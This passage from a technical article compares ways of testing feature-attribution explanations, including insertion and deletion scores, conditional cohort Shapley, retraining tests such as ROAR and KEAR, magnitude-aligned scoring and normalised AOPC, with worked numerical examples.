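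Larger patches give coarser explanations. Dividing a 224-pixel-wide image into 16 squares makes each one 56 pixels wide, too large to separate a bird's eye from its beak. In a table, the equivalent is switching dependent columns together. In the CERN data, a tester could switch the six momentum components and two charges, and recalculate the other eight columns after each switch. Every hybrid would then satisfy the equations, but energy would no longer have its own attribution.

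### Averages over real data

A more radical remedy is to stop creating hybrids. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, define a conditional ABC that uses only observed points. After k features, the height of the curve is the average output over all observations that are similar to the target on those k features. Five invented houses show how it works, with prices in thousands of dollars:

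| House | Large | Parking | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | yes | yes | 300 |
| A | yes | no | 240 |
| B | no | yes | 200 |
| C | no | no | 160 |
| D | no | no | 150 |

Every height on the curve is an average of real prices, starting at 210, the average for all five houses. Matching on size leaves the target and house A, with an average of 270, and matching on parking as well leaves only the target, at 300. The straight line from 210 to 300 is at 255 halfway along, so the conditional ABC is 15. Matching on parking first gives heights of 210, 250 and 300, and an ABC′ of 5.

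Cohort Shapley, an earlier method by the same three researchers' group, applies the Shapley formula to these averages. Its cost doubles with each extra feature, so the paper introduces a faster version, integrated-gradient cohort Shapley (IGCS). Instead of dropping dissimilar observations all at once, IGCS gradually reduces their weight. If $J_i$ is the set of features on which observation i differs from the target, the weighted average is

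$$\nu(z)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(z)\,f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i(z)},\qquad w_i(z)=\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-z_j).$$

All the $z_j$ rise together from 0 to 1, and each feature's attribution is the integral of the derivative with respect to its own $z_j$. The computation for each step grows only in proportion to the number of observations times the number of features.

On the 16 CERN features, two values counted as similar if they were within 10% of the feature's range. The table compares the conditional scores with scores from hybrids under the nearby-reference policy:

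| Method | Conditional ABC | Conditional ABC′ | Hybrid ABC | Hybrid ABC′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 9.176 | 5.807 | 5.884 |
| IGCS | 9.726 | 8.835 | 6.077 | 6.176 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.260 | 2.192 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| Kernel SHAP | not computed | not computed | 18.535 | 16.752 |

Methods that use hybrids do best on the hybrid test, but the ranking reverses on the conditional test, where methods that use observed averages do best. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional test can be unfair to integrated gradients. Integrated gradients also had to explain differences from individual collisions, about two million pairs in all, while the conditional curve always starts from the average of the data. The table therefore can't show which kind of attribution is better, but it does show that IGCS stays close to cohort Shapley with a fraction of the computation.

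Their larger example has 1,024 binary features, which record whether a molecule contains certain fragments. The output is a measure of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. Exact cohort Shapley is impossible here, so they compared IGCS with random sampling on 2,000 molecules:

| Method | Conditional ABC | Conditional ABC′ | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGCS, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.5 |
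| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.5 |
| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.5 |

Sampling took over 140 times as long, and its score was less than half as high. The sampled Shapley values are right on average, but with so many features, their random errors distort the ranking.

The conditional test doesn't require access to the model, so it also works on observed outcomes or a model's errors. But the user must define similarity for every feature, and a different definition changes the curve. The group of similar observations can also shrink quickly. If each match halved a group of 2,000 molecules, only the target would remain after about 11 features, and the order of the other 1,013 features would not affect the curve. Many fragments are rare, so the group actually shrinks more slowly, but the test still barely checks the end of the ranking.

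A feature that the model ignores can also receive credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. This is useful for finding indirect discrimination, but misleading for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Another approach is to train the model on inputs like the altered ones. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of their features removed. The random masks don't depend on any explanation, so the same copy can be used to test every attribution method. The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked features, never more than the largest share removed in fine-tuning, and records the loss of accuracy.

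To check the test itself, they took a reasonable explanation and added increasing amounts of noise. The version with the least noise should rank first, so the correct order is known. These are the results for Grad-CAM heat maps when the test removes the important pixels, where −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 means exactly the wrong way round:

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with the original model | 0.81 | −0.97 |
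| Removal and retraining (ROAR) | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best, though it was far from perfect on CIFAR-100. All four tests ranked the maps perfectly on both datasets when they kept the important pixels and removed the rest, which fits Wang and Wang's preference for LeRF. On film-review sentiment, the original model was already enough. The check is limited because telling a clean map from a noisy copy is easier than comparing two different methods.

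The fine-tuned copy is not the model the user wanted to explain. Hase and colleagues avoid this by training the original model on masked inputs from the start, adding a masked copy of every example in each batch. Only someone who controls the training can do this. Neither approach transfers easily to a comparison between two real houses, because a hybrid of two houses has no recorded price to train on, whereas a masked photograph of a bird can keep the label "bird".

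### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. The tester computes attributions for every training and test input, replaces the top-ranked fraction of features in each input with uninformative values, and trains a new model on the modified data. If the attributions found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate than the original.

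Hama and colleagues applied ROAR to Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients on the housing and CERN data. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the features, replacing continuous values with the mean and discrete ones with the most common value. They ranked features by absolute attribution and, as a control, by signed attribution. The prediction error doesn't depend on whether a feature pushes the output up or down, so ranking by absolute attribution should have done clearly better.

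Neither expectation held. The error rose almost linearly as features were removed, until all were removed, as though the top-ranked features mattered no more than the bottom-ranked ones. The signed order did almost as well as the absolute one. Hama and colleagues offer two possible reasons: neither method finds the features that matter for this task, or other features can replace the missing ones.

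Redundancy is very plausible for the CERN data, where half of the columns can be computed from the other half. A new network that isn't given a particle's energy can recover it from the momentum. But redundancy alone doesn't imply a straight line. If one feature has an exact copy, the error should stay low when either is removed and jump when both are. Averaging over thousands of rows with different rankings could smooth out these jumps. The explanation is less certain for the housing data, although amenities such as a gym and a pool may well occur together.

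Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, propose a different cause, the "sign issue". Removing the highest attributions first leaves the strongly negative ones until last. Those features can still carry a lot of information, which the new model learns to use. A feature can even raise a class's raw score and have a negative attribution for that class, because it raises another class's score more. Suppose two classes both have a raw score of 0, and a feature adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. The probability of the first class falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

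The sign issue can't be the main reason for the straight lines. The first remedy Cai and colleagues propose is ranking features by absolute value, but that order also gave nearly straight lines in Hama and colleagues' experiment. If negative features had been leaking much information, the signed order would also have done noticeably worse than the absolute one.

The pattern of missing values can also leak information. If a test replaces floor area with the mean only where area pushed the price up, a house with exactly the mean area is probably a large one. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. This leak could also flatten the curves, but the housing and CERN results don't isolate its effect. A random order would have helped, because its pattern of missing values carries no information.

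### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues also reverse the test with keep and retrain (KEAR), which keeps the top-ranked features, removes the rest and trains a new model. Higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. This handles redundancy more fairly. If the original model used only one of two identical features, an attribution that ranks the used one first is not penalized when the test removes the other.

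Their cheaper variants adapt the original model instead of training from scratch:

- **KAFT** keeps the top features and fine-tunes the whole model on part of the training data.
- **KAFT-C** fine-tunes only the final classification layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR.
- **|RAFT-C|** removes features by absolute attribution and fine-tunes the same final layer.

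With 90% of the features removed on three small image datasets, ROAR ranked the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all below random feature orders. KEAR and its variants consistently ranked integrated gradients first. The area between the KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| curves was 72.5, 20.0 and 21.7 on the three datasets for integrated gradients, and 39.5, 5.2 and 0.9 for SmoothGrad.

Cai and colleagues treat integrated gradients' win as evidence for these variants, because theory leads them to expect it. That reasoning is partly circular, since the test is meant to find out which method is best. Integrated gradients also shares its reference with the test, which gives it an advantage over the other two methods. It does not always score well on these variants, though. On a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, it scored only 3.3, barely distinguishable from random, while a version averaged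 over noisy inputs scored 30.1.

### A preference for blurry maps

With images, retraining also favors smoothed heat maps. Song and colleagues smoothed heat maps before running ROAR, using filters that used neither the model nor the photograph. This smoothing cannot add information about the model, but a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads local maxima improved it in 74. Results were similar for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce leaks through the shape of the mask, where the two filters improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons.

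The experiment with bird photographs suggests that this happens because a smooth map removes pixels in connected blocks, which takes away more information than removing scattered pixels. Across the unsmoothed maps, a simple measure of roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. The filtering experiment shows that smoothness improves the score by itself, which the correlation alone could not show because better methods might happen to produce smoother maps.

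This bias should have helped ROAR rank clean maps above noisy ones in Zheng and colleagues' check, because adding noise makes a map rougher. But ROAR ranked the noisy Grad-CAM maps higher. Information leaking through the mask's shape would explain this, since a clean map cuts out a recognisable shape and noise breaks it up. The two biases can therefore oppose each other, and which is stronger may depend on the method and the dataset.

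Columns in a table have no neighbours, so smoothing is not a concern, but leaks through missing values and the computation needed for retraining still are. Hama and colleagues' design, with two methods, two orders, six shares and five repetitions, requires training more than 100 networks per dataset. Wang and Wang add that the model changes at every step, so ROAR describes the dataset and type of model more than the particular model someone wanted to explain.

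## What the score leaves out

Even with perfectly realistic hybrids, the ABC score uses an attribution only to order the features. The attribution values don't otherwise affect the score.

### Attributions of very different sizes can tie

Here are two attributions for the two-house example, in thousands of dollars. The first is correct, and the second is made up.

| Feature | Correct | Made up |
|---|---|---|
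| Age | +40 | +900 |
| Parking space | +25 | +800 |
| Floor area | −60 | +700 |
| Sum | +5 | +2,400 |
| Insertion score | 100 | 100 |
| Deletion score | 100 | 100 |

The made-up attributions miss the real price difference of 5 by a wide margin, and they imply that losing 30 m² of floor area raises the price by $700,000. But both columns put age first, parking second and area last, so they produce the same curves. Doubling every attribution, or adding a constant to all of them, would also leave the scores unchanged. Hama and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and credit the point to Gomez and colleagues.

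Ties also happen in practice. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, ranked the seven features of a phone-price model by Shapley values that divide up the variance of the predictions, by average absolute SHAP values and by LIME. The three rankings were identical, so each method scored 0.980 on a deletion test, compared with 0.666 for random orders. The sizes of the attributions still differed, and the SHAP shares gave ratings, storage and battery less total credit than those three features account for on their own.

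Whether this is a fault depends on how the attributions are meant to be read. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the same list of attributions can be read as a prediction of how far the output will move, a ranking, or a way to select the important features. Insertion and deletion areas test only the ranking. That is enough for some uses. For example, US lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons, but they need not describe how or why each one counted against the applicant. A house buyer who wants to know what the parking space is worth also needs the size of its attribution to be accurate.

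The simplest check on the size of the attributions is whether they sum to f(x′) − f(x). Sarpong and Commey list this as a separate test and note that methods with the completeness property pass it trivially. Wrong attributions can also pass easily, since swapping the attributions for age and area still gives a sum of 5.

A stricter test is infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues include among the measures they compare. Adapted to hybrid points, it picks random sets of features S and averages

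$$\Bigl(\sum_{j\in S}A_j-\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)\Bigr)^2 .$$

The correct house attributions have zero error on every set, but when features interact, no attribution can achieve this. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, removing one changes nothing, so each attribution should be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the attributions should also sum to 1.

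### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2024, tried to build size into the insertion and deletion tests themselves. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) compares two curves. The model response, MR, is the class probability after k steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without reversing direction. The density response, DR, is the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the first k features:

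$$\text{DR}_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}|A_i|}{\sum_{i\le N}|A_i|}.$$

The gap |MR − DR| is the alignment penalty. The insertion score is the area under the model response minus the area of the penalty. For deletion, DR is the share of attribution that remains, and the score adds the penalty because lower scores are better.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a warplane. A variant of integrated gradients produced a noisy heat map with a model response of 0.992, slightly above the 0.975 for the much cleaner map from guided backpropagation. Subtracting the penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which put guided backpropagation ahead.

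Wherever the density response is below the model response, MR − (MR − DR) equals DR, so the score depends only on how concentrated the heat map is and not on the model's output. This is typical for a noisy map, because the classifier's confidence recovers long before the first k pixels have accumulated most of the attribution. Clean maps therefore score better on MAS partly because they are clean. Discarding negative signals, as guided backpropagation does, makes maps cleaner but not necessarily more accurate.

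In the main experiment, Walker and colleagues altered heat maps for 1,000 images from each of two collections, using two classifiers. Adding a constant to every pixel of the heat maps left the ordinary insertion and deletion scores unchanged but changed the MAS scores by 20% to 28%. Adding random noise gave less consistent results. On satellite images with a vision transformer, the insertion score changed by 3.77% under the ordinary test and 18.16% under MAS, but on ImageNet with ResNet-101 it changed by 14.17% and 14.65%.

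They also measured how consistently each score ranks three attribution methods across images, where 1 means perfect agreement. For insertion minus deletion on ImageNet, MAS raised the agreement from 0.657 to 0.715 with ResNet-101 and from 0.448 to 0.650 with the transformer. Replacing the usual blurred or black reference also changed the rankings less with MAS.

Some of this improvement follows from the definition, because the density response depends only on the heat map and changing the reference cannot affect it. Including such a term tends to make a score steadier, whether or not the score becomes more accurate. Walker and colleagues also chose methods whose maps looked very different, which made them easier to rank consistently.

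MAS uses absolute values, so changing an attribution from +60 to −60 doesn't affect the score if the order stays the same. It also uses shares, so multiplying every attribution by ten changes nothing. Walker and colleagues consider this insensitivity to scale desirable, but it means MAS cannot check whether attributions are correct in dollars.

Later papers have adopted MAS without changing this. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses MAS alongside the ordinary scores for models that combine images and text. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, applies MAS only to images with a higher class probability than the blurred reference. This rule shows why MAS does not transfer directly to regression. The first house is cheaper than the second, so the pair would fail the rule, and the price also passes through 285 on its way from 220 to 225.

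A regression test can compare sizes directly, without turning them into shares. After k switches, the predicted output is f(x) plus the sum of the first k attributions, and the real output is already available from the ABC test. For the two houses, the correct attributions give predictions of 220, 260, 285 and 225, which match the insertion curve. The made-up attributions give a prediction of 1,120 after the first switch, when the model's output is 260.

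In the three-feature worked example, the Shapley values predict an insertion curve of 10, 12.25, 13.5, 14.5, while the model gives 10, 13, 13.5, 14.5. The largest gap is 0.75 on both the insertion and deletion curves. Checking both curves matters because attributions of 3, 0.5 and 1 would match their own insertion curve perfectly but miss two points on the deletion curve by 1.5 each.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

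Kernel SHAP had an insertion score of 0.628 on the Bangalore houses and 18.535 on the CERN collisions with nearby references. The first score is in tens of millions of rupees and the second is in GeV, so the higher number does not mean that Kernel SHAP explains collisions better. Converting both to a common scale would not make them comparable, because the highest attainable score also depends on how the model uses its features.

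Two additive models can both go from 0 at the target to 4.5 at the reference and have the same best order, 1, 2, 3.

| | Effects of features 1, 2, 3 | Insertion curve | ABC and ABC′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 4, 0.5, 0 | 0, 4, 4.5, 4.5 | 4 |

A perfect attribution scores four times as high on model B, only because one feature does most of the work there.

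Interactions make the problem worse. Edin and colleagues compare four small models that all return 1 when their four inputs are 1 and 0 when the inputs are 0. They use the AOPC, here the average fall in output over the four deletion steps. Multiplying it by 4 and subtracting 2.5 gives the deletion score ABC′, so their limits convert directly:

| Model | Lowest and highest AOPC | Lowest and highest ABC′ |
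|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 to 0.75 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 to 0.90 | −1.1 to 1.1 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 to 0.60 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 to 0.925 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The best order for the "or" model scores −0.1, which is lower than the 0.1 scored by the worst order for the "and" model. Adding the insertion and deletion scores removes this shift, and the highest sum is 0.8 for both models. But the highest sums for the two linear models are 1.0 and 2.2, so sums cannot be compared between models either.

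### Scaling by the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues propose dividing out these limits:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest AOPC}}{\text{highest AOPC}-\text{lowest AOPC}}.$$

The formula in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lowest. With the lowest subtracted, the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1 for any model.

Edin and colleagues tested this on twelve language models, five text datasets and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, the highest attainable AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

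The next table shows how similar the rankings were before and after normalisation, as a Kendall correlation, where 1 means no change.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, MoRF | Ranking of models, LeRF | Ranking of methods, MoRF | Ranking of methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
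| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods, though SNLI with LeRF was an exception. It cannot change which method scores best on a single input, because every method's score goes through the same formula. The method rankings changed only because normalising gives each input a different weight in the average.

Large differences between models remained. DecompX, a method designed for transformers, had a normalised MoRF score of 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model fits the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but they did not test this.

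In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth compare models differently. They train each model on images with one patch missing, then delete each patch on its own and correlate the fall in output with the patch's attribution. A rank correlation has no units and doesn't depend on how concentrated the effects are. However, single deletions miss redundancy, as they did in Zhou and Shah's film review.

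The same normalisation works for ABC, and the straight line cancels out. In the worked example, insertion scores range from −0.5 to 2.5, so the Shapley order's score of 2 becomes 0.83. Its deletion score of 0.5 is the highest possible, so it becomes 1. However, a score of zero now means the order is the worst possible, rather than no better than guessing. In this example, random orders average 0.5 on both tests, which could look like moderate success.

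The summed score avoids this problem. Reversing an order flips the sign of ABC + ABC′, so the lowest sum is always the negative of the highest, and dividing by the highest is enough to normalize the score. The result is 1 for the best order, −1 for the worst and 0 on average for random orders. This normalization also requires one search instead of two.

For up to about 20 differing features, the recursion over subsets described earlier finds the limits exactly. For more features, Edin and colleagues use beam search, usually keeping five partial orders, although AG-News needed 1,000. With 38 features and five partial orders, they estimate that beam search takes 7,220 model runs per pair, or 2.8 million for the 391 Bangalore pairs, far fewer than the 47 million for Kernel SHAP. Beam search can miss the best order, so a normalised score above 1 means the search was too narrow.

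In regression, averaging normalised scores can give too much weight to pairs for which every order produces nearly the same curve. The denominator, which is the pair's best score, is then tiny, so a trivial difference between two rankings can give one a score of 0 and the other a score of 1. Dividing the total score over all pairs by the total of the best scores keeps such pairs from dominating. It does not help with pairs where the best order gets its score from impossible hybrids, so the curves for those pairs still need to be checked.

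### What a high score doesn't establish

A feature can matter to a model even if it doesn't help predict the real outcome. Delbianco and Tohmé's second model forecasts the size of retail orders from 15 features, and on new orders it did slightly worse than always predicting the average. Their attribution still scored 0.412 on the deletion test, compared with 0.325 for random orderings of the features, because it correctly described what the model had learned, useless as that was for forecasting. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, distinguish a feature's importance to the model from its importance in the data.

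The score also doesn't measure stability, because each test uses one target and one attribution. A method could rank age first for one house and last for an almost identical one. It could score well on both if the model really behaves that way, and could still score well on average if the method is erratic. Gevaert and colleagues measure stability separately with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution under small changes to the input.

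Retraining can also make attributions unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally suitable models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. For two interchangeable features, either order disagrees with half of the models. Both orders can get the top ABC score, each on its own model.

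A high score also doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone. People may misread a correct explanation or be convinced by a wrong one. Edin and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect explanations persuaded physicians to accept an incorrect diagnosis. Only user studies can show whether an explanation helps, but Gevaert and colleagues point out that these are hard to run and that their results may not carry over to other datasets.

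### Agreement with other quality measures

Shanklin and colleagues compare three widely used measures: infidelity, the fall in output after removing the selected features, and the fall after keeping only those features. They prove that for any two of these measures, there is a model and a pair of explanations that the two measures rank in opposite orders. They argue that such disagreements usually arise because the measures test different claims about the model, not because they measure a single quality with error, so the tester should choose the measure that matches the claim being made about the model.

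Experiments on images support the same conclusion. Gevaert and colleagues compared deletion, insertion and other measures on eight datasets and concluded that they capture different properties of a heat map. Results on one dataset often did not hold on another. DeepSHAP, which has stronger theoretical support, did not always outperform DeepLIFT, which takes less compute. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running the measures again for each new use.

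Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, ask which properties a deletion test rewards. They derive two quantities, stability and target sensitivity, from the singular values of a matrix that shows how a method distributes each class score over the pixels. Stability is high when the method does not amplify noise, and target sensitivity is high when different classes get different explanations. The two can conflict. For example, a method that spreads every class score evenly over the image is very stable but gives every class the same explanation. On handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, deletion tests captured this trade-off only partially.

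Comparing attributions with known answers is a better test where such answers exist, as in the artificial models of *AttributionLab*. Such answers are rare for real data, but Hama and colleagues note that physics provides a partial one for the CERN collisions, because the particles' charges should not affect the mass. Even this check is ambiguous, because a large attribution to a charge could mean either that the attribution is wrong or that the network has learned to use the charge.
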